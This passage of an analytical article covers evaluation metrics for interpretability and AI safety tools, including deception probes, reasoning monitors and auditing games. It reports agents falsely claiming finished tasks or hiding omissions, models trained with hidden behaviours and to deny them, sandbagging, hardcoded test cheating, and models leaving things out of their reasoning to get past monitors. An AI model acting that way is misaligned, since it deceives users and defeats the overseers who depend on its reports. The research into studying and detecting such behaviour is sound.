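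An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. In another control, Chanin shuffled the directions of a real SAE so that each latent had the wrong one. Sparse probing fell from 0.858 to 0.857, and sae-probes and automated interpretation stayed at 0.881 and 0.790, because all three use only the encoder's output. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP dropped to about zero. A good score on the first three measures is therefore no evidence that the model uses a latent's direction, which matters when researchers try to change the model's behaviour by adding or removing that direction.

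### Why reconstruction error separates SAEs best

Mean squared reconstruction error distinguished the four dissimilar SAEs better than any of the six measures did. Its spread between SAEs was 14.2 times its fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, the best of the six, and 1.8 for automated interpretation.

This shows that reconstruction error is reliable, which is unsurprising because evaluators can compute it on any activations without choosing concepts, training probes or using another language model. Training also reduces this error, so a change in the design or the training objective is likely to affect it directly. Hall Maudslay and colleagues found the same pattern with syntactic probes, where each model did best on the metric closest to its training loss.

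The similar variants show why reliability is not enough. A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller nested SAEs, each of which must learn to reconstruct the activations by itself. Chanin's variants differed in how many nested SAEs each training step included, from one to four. Reconstruction error ranked the variants in the same order in all three training runs, with fewer nested SAEs scoring better. This is expected if the nested SAEs compete with the full one during training. The metric detected the extra requirement, but that requirement is meant to produce better concepts in exchange for slightly worse reconstruction.

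With five latents, sae-probes also ranked the same variant first in all three runs, but it was the one with two nested SAEs. Two of the most dependable metrics in the audit therefore rank different SAEs first, and more training runs would probably not change that. The choice depends on whether the SAE is meant to replace the original activations or to isolate concepts that people can name.

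## Deception detectors and other safety monitors

The practical purpose of a deception detector is to alert someone when a model is misleading its users or developers. Many detectors are probes trained on activations, like the probes for grammar. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive case scores above a random honest one. But an operator needs to know how many deceptive cases the detector catches before there are too many false alarms to check.

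### From activations to a ranking

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common way to train such a probe:

1. Take a true statement, such as *The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth*, and feed it to the model as if it were the model's own reply.
2. Do this twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
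3. Record the model's activations for each token of the reply except the last five, so that the recording stops before the statement turns out true or false.
4. Train a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell which instruction came first.

The reply's wording is the same both times, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the model's activations. The probe scores each token of a new reply and averages the scores.

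The result is a number with no natural cut-off. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) gave this as their reason for using AUROC to compare five probes of this general kind in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Accuracy requires a threshold, and no threshold means the same thing for different types of probe, or for familiar and unfamiliar data. They explicitly chose a metric to fit the probes' output, and the choice is sensible for comparing probes.

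They also cite an earlier argument that the ranking is what matters in monitoring. This is only partly right, because someone who has time to read the 50 most suspicious transcripts each day depends only on the top of the ranking, and AUROC gives every part of it equal weight.

Suppose a test has 100 honest transcripts and 10 deceptive ones. The detector gives its highest scores to two honest transcripts, followed by all 10 deceptive ones and then the other 98 honest ones. Each deceptive transcript scores above 98 of the 100 honest ones, so AUROC is 0.98. An operator who can accept a false positive rate of 2% catches all 10, but one who can accept only 1% has to set the threshold above the second honest transcript and catches none. AUROC equals the detection rate averaged over all false positive rates, so performance at rates below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to it.

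### A probe with an AUROC of 0.979

Real probes can behave much like this example. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps, under pressures such as service limits or notices that threatened the agent's future. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of queries, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. A language model judge compared each agent's reports with the record of its actions and labelled misleading reports as falsification, concealment or equivocation (evasive wording).

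The researchers then ran the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with public weights, and trained probes on its activations. These are the results for real transcripts from Gemini models:

| Target | Deceptive / other transcripts | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three types | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

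For falsification, the percentages correspond to 7, 21 and 37 transcripts. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate behind the 18.9% estimate could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues rightly conclude that a high AUROC does not ensure high sensitivity when false alarms must be rare.

The percentages in the table also count different things. The detection rate is per transcript, so one alert anywhere in a deceptive transcript counts as a detection. The false positive rate is per turn, and the agents' runs average 16 turns. If 1% of turns cause a false alarm, between 1% and 16% of honest transcripts could contain at least one, depending on how the alarms cluster. The share would be about 15% if false alarms were independent across turns. If the false positive rate were instead 1% per transcript, the probe would catch at most 18.9% of deceptive transcripts,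 and probably less.

GLM-4.7-Flash only processed the transcripts of the agent that wrote the reports, so the probe can't detect anything in that agent's activations that the transcripts leave out. A language model that reads the same transcripts would therefore be a natural baseline, as it was for verbalisers.

Bajwa and Poesio's probes take as input the activations of the model under study, Llama-3.1-8B. On test data similar to the training data, the probes' AUROC for deception ranged from 0.948 to 1. The table shows their results on two unfamiliar datasets combined, with 398 deceptive and 398 honest examples. "Difference of means" is a simpler probe that scores activations along the line from the average honest activation to the average deceptive one.

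| Probe | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, average over tokens | 0.722 | 7.5% |
| Difference of means, last token | 0.696 | 3.3% |
| Logistic regression, learned weighting of tokens | 0.685 | 5.5% |
| Difference of means, average over tokens | 0.679 | 1.8% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 2.3% |

Flagging transcripts at random would catch 1%, so even the best of these probes is of little use at this threshold. The probe with the lowest AUROC caught only two more examples than the probe with the next-lowest AUROC.

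Probes with nearly the same AUROC can have very different detection rates. On familiar data, one of Bajwa and Poesio's probes for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) had an AUROC of 0.976 and caught 86.2% of cases at a false positive rate of 1%. The AgentDecept probe had almost the same AUROC but caught only 18.9%, even though its false alarms were counted more leniently.

AUROC is also convenient because it works on small test sets. One of the two unfamiliar datasets has only 27 honest examples, so a single false alarm is a rate of 3.7%. The dataset is therefore too small to measure detection at a 1% false alarm rate, but AUROC can still be computed, and it is above 0.95 for four of the five probes.

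### What the alerts would look like

AUROC does not depend on how common deception is, but the share of alerts that are correct does. Suppose a company screens 100,000 transcripts, 100 of them deceptive, with a detector that catches 19% of the deceptive transcripts and falsely flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 19 deceptive transcripts and 999 honest ones, so only about 2% of its alerts would be correct.

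    true alerts:    19% of 100       =     19
    false alerts:    1% of 99,900    =    999
    all alerts:                         1,018

About one alert in 54 is real, and the detector misses 81 deceptive transcripts. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate per turn could produce a 15% rate per transcript, in which case the 19 true alerts would be mixed with about 15,000 false ones.

A detector like this could still serve as a filter that takes little compute. Reviewers would read 1,018 transcripts instead of 100,000, and deception would be about 19 times as common in those as in the full set. But reviewers would not see the 81 deceptive transcripts that the probe missed.

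The detector could flag only about one in 5,000 honest transcripts for half its alerts to be real at the same detection rate. Measuring a false-alarm rate that low takes many thousands of honest transcripts.

### What AUROC can answer

In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai study how far a model's activations encode different types of lie, such as fabrications and omissions. They are not trying to build a working detector. They defend AUROC as a measure of how well a probe separates lies from honest answers overall, without tuning for a particular use. The metric suits their question, but they acknowledge that a deployed detector would need strict limits on false positives, and leave that to future work.

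Their experiments address the question less directly, because they mostly train a probe on some lies and test it on others. One test dataset contains cases where a model denies knowing how to do something hazardous. On this dataset, a logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.14 at an early layer and 0.13 at a later one. Scores that far below 0.5 mean that the probe reliably ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies, so reversing its rankings would give 0.86 and 0.87. Probes trained on half of the same dataset, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive, reached 0.94 and 0.95 on the other half. The activations evidently contained the information, and the low scores mean only that the pattern learned from one kind of lie was reversed in another.

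Moustafa and colleagues also report recall at a default threshold, which can mislead without a false positive rate. On another dataset, the later-layer probe caught 76% of lies but had an AUROC of 0.31. A flagged lie always scores higher than an unflagged honest answer, so AUROC must be at least the recall times the share of honest answers left unflagged. That share is therefore at most 0.31/0.76, or 41%, and the probe must also have flagged at least 59% of the honest answers.

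Natarajan and colleagues draw a conclusion for operators from AUROC. Across ten datasets, their default probe scored between 0.374 and 0.984, averaging 0.689. They trained further probes with instructions that named a specific type of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. The best single probe raised the average to 0.721, and picking the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 figure is optimistic because they picked the probes after seeing the results. However, in a separate test on artificial examples of 16 types of deception, the probe trained for a given type beat the default on 12 of them.

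They recommend that organisations decide which deception worries them most and choose a probe to match, which seems sensible. They also write that matched probes "substantially reduce false positive burden", but their evidence is a rise in AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697 on one dataset. An operator can't work out from that rise how many false alarms to expect. Bajwa and Poesio's probe with an AUROC of 0.696 caught only 3.3% of deceptive cases at a false positive rate of 1%.

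### Lies that researchers can produce on demand

A better threshold metric would not fix unreliable labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack reliable examples of the deception that most concerns them, strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. For example, a model might act helpful during testing so that its developers release it. Existing tests mostly use lies that researchers can get a model to tell on demand, and Smith and colleagues give three reasons why these may not be strategic deception.

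Some behaviour that looks deceptive is closer to a reflex than a strategy. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice, but the model is probably responding to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything. The paper compares this to a dog that has learned to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden. To find out whether behaviour is strategic, researchers would have to change what the listener seems to know and see whether the behaviour changes too.

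Other lies are role-play. MASK, an honesty benchmark, has a model play a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention, then assured the President that everything was secure. MASK counts this as dishonest, although an actor who said the same line on stage would not be deceiving anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, though they acknowledge that the question itself may have made the model suspicious.

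A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and count it as a lie when the model contradicts that belief in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. If Gemini had come to believe the instruction, its claim to be Qwen was a sincere mistake.

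The instruction-pair probes were trained on labels that record which role the model was told to play. The labels work the same way in the small dataset where most of Bajwa and Poesio's probes did well, because the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the instructions differ. In the larger dataset the answers differ, and no probe scored above 0.706. The high scores on the small dataset may therefore reflect its similarity to the training data more than an ability to recognise deception.

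If Smith and colleagues are right, low scores are also hard to interpret, because a detector that responded only to strategic deception could fail a test whose examples are reflexes and role-play.

### Five ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but incomplete. One is to detect statements that the model itself believes to be false, whatever its motive. Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to know what the model believes. A detector of false statements could also miss deception by omission. In one AgentDecept task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the additions a user had requested in Spotify but abandoned the removals, and it reported only the additions. Questioning the model afterwards, as Smith and colleagues suggest, might help because the model would have to admit or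 deny the omission.

Labels can also come from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, few people would dispute labeling its answer deceptive. But this method labels a deceptive answer honest whenever the written reasoning doesn't mention the deception, so a detector that only responds to words about deceiving people could get a perfect score.

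Researchers can also fine-tune a model, for example on invented documents, to give it a known false belief and then train it to lie about that belief. But they still have to check that the model holds the belief, which is as hard as with any other model, and harder if they have trained it not to admit the belief. Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman may adapt its replies to that belief while refusing to reveal it.

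Smith and colleagues leave open whether detectors trained on easy lies will also work on strategic ones. They argue that nobody can check this without examples of strategic deception, and a developer would want such a check before delaying a release because of a detector's alerts.

The remaining option is to study agents that take actions, since an action can contradict what the agent says. This looks like the most useful of the five options, provided that researchers claim no more than the labels support. In AgentDecept, for example, the judge compares reports with the record and, as Zhang and colleagues state, does not assess the agent's intent. An agent that falsely claims to have deleted emails might be careless or hiding a failure. The distinction matters little to a user who needed the emails deleted. An AUROC of 0.979 is evidence about detecting reports of this kind, but much weaker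 evidence about detecting a model that plans to mislead its developers. Smith and colleagues also think that detecting specific, observable behaviour may be more tractable for now than detecting strategic deception.

### Monitors that read written reasoning

Developers also use language models to monitor other models' actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble. The UK AI Security Institute studies how well this works. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended.

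To measure a monitor's accuracy, researchers need cases where they already know the correct prediction. In the tests in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a monitor receives the task and the model's reasoning, but not its final answer, and must predict something about the model's behaviour. Some tests add an outside influence, such as a hint at the answer, and the monitor must identify it. In others, the monitor must say which theorems the model applies. Some tasks leave out information, and the monitor must predict whether the model will admit the gap or claim to have finished.

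*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows that a monitor's performance depends on its skill and on how much the written reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. This second quantity is I(Z; O | X), where X is the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. If it is zero, reading the reasoning can't help even a perfect monitor. A low score can therefore come from uninformative reasoning or from a weak monitor. A high score can come partly from the task description, so a useful comparison is a monitor that reads only the task.

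Monitorability scores provide only a little information about reasoning that a model does not write down. If a strong monitor misses a hint that changed the answer, the text probably left out something important, but the score does not show what the model did instead. If the monitor catches the hints, the text revealed the influences that researchers planted, though the model may still leave out others that nobody thought to test.

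For this reason, researchers also measure what a model could do without its written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how capable a model is when it writes no reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these measures "imperfect proxies" for monitorability. A model that could solve a problem without written reasoning may still write out its reasoning in full. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control with monitorability scores in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the test.

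Models appear to be getting harder to monitor, though it is less clear by how much. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. This trend also weakens the case for taking deception labels from written reasoning, a practice Smith and colleagues considered sound for the models of 2025.

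AISI's tests measure what models can do more than what they usually do. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the models left things out of their reasoning because testers had told them to, and AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. In a separate test of whether models could get past a monitor, the success rate excluded runs in which the model refused to try. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but it overstates how often the model would evade the monitor if refusals counted.

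*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers report several indicators instead of one score. It describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, ending with the monitor catching the harm, and assigns an indicator to each. Because one failure can affect several indicators, the paper advises looking for the earliest condition that does not hold.

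## Choosing a metric from the question

An operator who has time to check 50 alerts a day can work out what a detector's score needs to measure. Researchers who ask what a model has learned, or why it gave an answer, rarely start with anything that specific. Recent proposals try to give them a specific starting point before they choose a method.

### What the explanation claims

Suppose an explanation of why a model rated a film review positive selects the words *superb* and *beautiful*. This could mean that those words were necessary for that rating, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough on their own, which sufficiency tests. Shanklin and colleagues proved that such metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and they trace the disagreement to this ambiguity. More accurate measurement would not remove it, because the metrics test different claims.

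They propose a general formula, the faithfulness functional, that makes an evaluator's choices explicit:

    faithfulness = A [ ℓ(s(x), s(x′)) ]   with x′ drawn from ν

Here x is the original input and s(x) is the model's score for it. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs x′ to compare with the original. The rule ℓ defines which responses from the model count in the explanation's favour, and A combines the results. Four familiar metrics look like this:

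| Metric | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The selected words alone | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the selected words | The score falls | One comparison |
| Infidelity | Many altered inputs | The score changes by the predicted amount | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features replaced | The score falls further for groups with more total importance | Correlation |

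Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The formula covers metrics that feed altered inputs to a fixed model, but not those that retrain or alter the model, such as circuit metrics.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, to show how a setting can justify these choices. A notice gives the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and the regulation's official interpretation requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

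Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose these reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision:

1. Group related inputs into factors, such as credit history.
2. Pick a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Switch the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, and record how much each switch raises the risk score. Average each factor's effect over all possible orders. This average is its Shapley share.
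4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues started from this procedure and derived a metric that it maximises, a variant of faithfulness correlation. The procedure gets the best possible score by construction, so the score can't justify it. The metric is useful because it shows which choices need a separate justification.

The setting strongly favours a reference close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and it should show applicants where they fell short. One of the regulation's examples compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows a reference close to the approval line, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every input.

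The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
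| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit checks | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent credit checks. If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either listed factor.

Ranking by the last column does not always work. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. In this example, the ranking would also select a poor pair, credit history and credit use. Correcting both lowers the score by only 4, compared with 5.5 for the two factors in the original notice and 7 for missed payments and credit use.

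The regulation doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it gives no rule for dividing joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open and defer the assessment rule and the method of combination to future work. The written regulation, official examples and stated purpose settled only one of the two choices they examined, and most interpretability studies have much less guidance.

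### Ranking parsers by their usefulness

Parser developers could avoid choosing between annotation schemes by building each parser into a program with a practical purpose and measuring how well the program worked. Miyao, Sætre and colleagues did this in *Task-oriented Evaluation of Syntactic Parsers and Their Representations* (2008), using a program that finds interacting proteins in biomedical abstracts. In the sentence *IL-8 recognizes and activates CXCR1*, for example, the program uses the path of grammatical links from one protein through *recognizes* to the other.

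Without a parser, the program's F1 was 51.1. It ranged from 54.5 to 56.1 across seven parsers trained on newspaper text, all supplying dependencies in the same format. The choice of parser made little difference to accuracy but a large difference to speed. The parser that gave the highest F1 took 2,806 seconds to process the abstracts, while one that gave an F1 0.9 points lower took 136 seconds.

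The program also scored lower when Miyao and colleagues gave it Penn Treebank brackets instead of dependencies. With the best parser, F1 dropped from 56.1 to 52.1. The researchers acknowledge that a different way of extracting information from the brackets might have done better, and that another task could produce different results. They report no standard parsing scores, so their study can't show whether the two kinds of ranking agree.

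A later series of competitions made that comparison possible. In the first, held in 2017, nine teams submitted 49 sets of parses in many formats, from parsers trained on very different amounts of text, so it was hard to tell why one parser did better than another. *The 2018 Shared Task on Extrinsic Parser Evaluation* (Fares, Oepen and colleagues, 2018) required a single dependency format and limited the training data. The organizers tested the parsers on three applications: extracting biological events, working out which words a negation applies to, and identifying who holds an opinion. For nine parsers, they could compare the results with LAS, the percentage of words with the correct head and label.

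| Application | Rank correlation with LAS |
|---|---|
| Opinions | 0.75 |
| Biological events | 0.57 |
| Negation | 0.05 |
| Average rank over all three | 0.67 |

(These values come from the paper's correlation matrix. Its text gives 0.63 for events, apparently because it swaps two numbers.) With only nine parsers, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily be due to chance. LAS was thus a reasonable guide to performance on opinion analysis but almost useless as a guide to performance on negation. Parser rankings also differed between applications. The rankings for events and negation had a correlation of −0.41, and Fares and colleagues concluded that no parser suits all needs.

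A task-based score can also depend on output format in an unintended way. ArmParser got only about 61% of labelled links right, compared with over 80% for the leading parsers, yet it tied for first place on negation. Fares and colleagues call this an unwarranted reward, because ArmParser had split 1,089 sentences into more than 2,000 pieces and the scoring program then compared its output with a shortened, easier gold standard.

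### Testing explanations on a task

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) proposes "task-grounded objective evaluation". Researchers would choose a task, such as debugging, and check whether an automatic metric predicts how well people perform it with the explanations. Even then, the metric would cheaply complement tests with people but not fully replace them. On this view, the claim that sparse or stable explanations are better is a hypothesis that may hold for some tasks and not others.

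Such checks are uncommon. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to survey 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences, and found that 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. They also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. These figures are approximate, because the second survey is small and the language model's answers matched a human reader's on 22 of the 25 they checked.

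In an auditing exercise, researchers plant a flaw in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and combined each method with two ways of training the model not to confess.

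The investigator is an AI agent that can chat with the target model and use one other tool. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses at the behaviour, and a language model judges whether any of them is correct. With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a second model that writes varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Steering the target's activations towards honesty lowered it to 22.3%.

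Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit overall, but they did help with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in one group of models. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which picked out latents related to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two tools that only generate text, so the SAE result would look strong only if reported without these comparisons.

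SAEs' record on other practical tasks is mixed. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite studies in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods at steering a model's behaviour. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which strengthening SAE latents improved a model's code on problems that needed regular expressions (search patterns for text). It also cites work suggesting that SAEs are promising for detecting concepts when data are scarce or corrupted, but often fail on unfamiliar data.

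### What an audit can and can't measure

A score in AuditBench depends on the tool and the agent together, so a low score doesn't prove that the tool's output lacked the evidence. In models trained to cheat on programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, the SAE returned latents about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Agents also ignored some tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered the simple version of text completion, they never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and expect it may narrow as agents improve.

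Results from one group of models did not always transfer to another. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained with documents and given the weaker training against confessing. On models given the stronger training, the same tools did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone. Nobody knows which group most resembles a future model with a flaw that no one planted.

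Like recall, the AuditBench score doesn't penalise false positives. Nine wrong guesses don't lower it if the tenth is right, and because every model has a planted behaviour, the test can't measure how often an agent would accuse a harmless one. Other exercises include harmless models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models, though the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a human team looking for models that hid their abilities classified one of five correctly after 160 person-hours and two after another 80. Each exercise had only five models, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

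Larger tests require a lot of compute. AuditBench compared 13 sets of tools on 56 models, with 16 runs for each pairing, or 11,648 investigations in total. Sheshadri and colleagues considered it impractical to repeat full investigations for every design decision, so while developing the tools they ran a quick check on 12 models to see whether a tool's output was informative about the hidden behaviour.

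Such a check is a sensible use of a metric that fits the output, because it lets a developer test whether a new filter has removed useful information without a slow and noisy full audit. It can't show whether the tool helps an investigator, as the SAE's programming latents demonstrate. A metric that fits the output is also the right choice when the hypothesis is about the output itself, as DSpr was for Hewitt and Manning's distance hypothesis.

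### Claims that could turn out false

Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to meet three scientific standards: they should be falsifiable (some test could prove them wrong), be reproducible, and predict what the model will do in new conditions. They rate four families of methods by their own judgment, not by measurement, and find that none meets all three standards. Attention meets none, SAEs fail reproducibility, and probing meets reproducibility but gets a "maybe" on the other two.

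The standards apply to claims more than to methods. It is hard to say how low a UUAS would have refuted the broad claim that BERT contains syntax trees. Hewitt and Manning's suggestion that distance explains verb agreement was much easier to test, and Diego-Simón and colleagues' results mostly counted against it.

A successful prediction is weak evidence for an explanation if a rival explanation predicts the same result. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a question about machine translation that also shows how much the choice of metric matters.

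### One question, five metrics

*The doctor lost a stethoscope* doesn't reveal the doctor's gender, but a Spanish translation has to choose between *el doctor* and *la doctora*. If a model chooses *el doctor*, is that because of the profession?

In Lee and colleagues' example, researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose masculine forms. Every doctor in the training data is a man, and vice versa. The researchers want to know whether the neuron responds to "doctor", which would suggest bias, or to "man", which would not.

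F1, IoU and correlation measure how well a description agrees with a neuron's activations. On sentences like those in the training data, "doctor" and "man" apply to exactly the same cases, so both descriptions get the same score on each metric, even if the sample includes many sentences that don't activate the neuron.

Ablating the neuron (switching it off) in these sentences makes masculine forms less likely. This shows that the neuron affects the translation, but both descriptions predict that result.

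**Agreement on sentences that separate the descriptions.** The researchers now add women who are doctors and men who are nurses. Here are some invented results for 100 sentences of each kind:

| Person in the sentence | Sentences that activate the neuron |
|---|---|
| Male doctor | 100 |
| Male nurse | 90 |
| Female doctor | 10 |
| Female nurse | 0 |

"Man" now has an IoU of 190/210, or 0.90, and "doctor" has 110/290, or 0.38, so the neuron mainly responds to stated gender. These scores don't explain the translation, because the original sentence states no gender and another part of the model could still associate doctors with masculine forms.

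The researchers could measure how the translation changes when they replace *doctor* with *neighbour* in many sentences that give no clue to gender. If the model chooses the masculine form for 98% of doctors and 80% of neighbours, the profession makes a difference of 18 percentage points. The 98% alone would exaggerate the bias because Spanish often uses the masculine by default. This metric comes closest to the original question and requires no interpretability method, but it doesn't locate the cause inside the model, and it covers only the professions that someone thought to test. Lee and colleagues hope that interpretability could eventually reveal such associations before anyone has thought of a test for them.

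**Success of a repair.** If the aim is to remove the bias, the researchers can alter the part of the model they suspect and measure whether the 18-point gap shrinks. A change that makes *la doctora* more likely everywhere could also close the gap, so they would have to check that the model still writes *el doctor* when the sentence says the doctor is a man.
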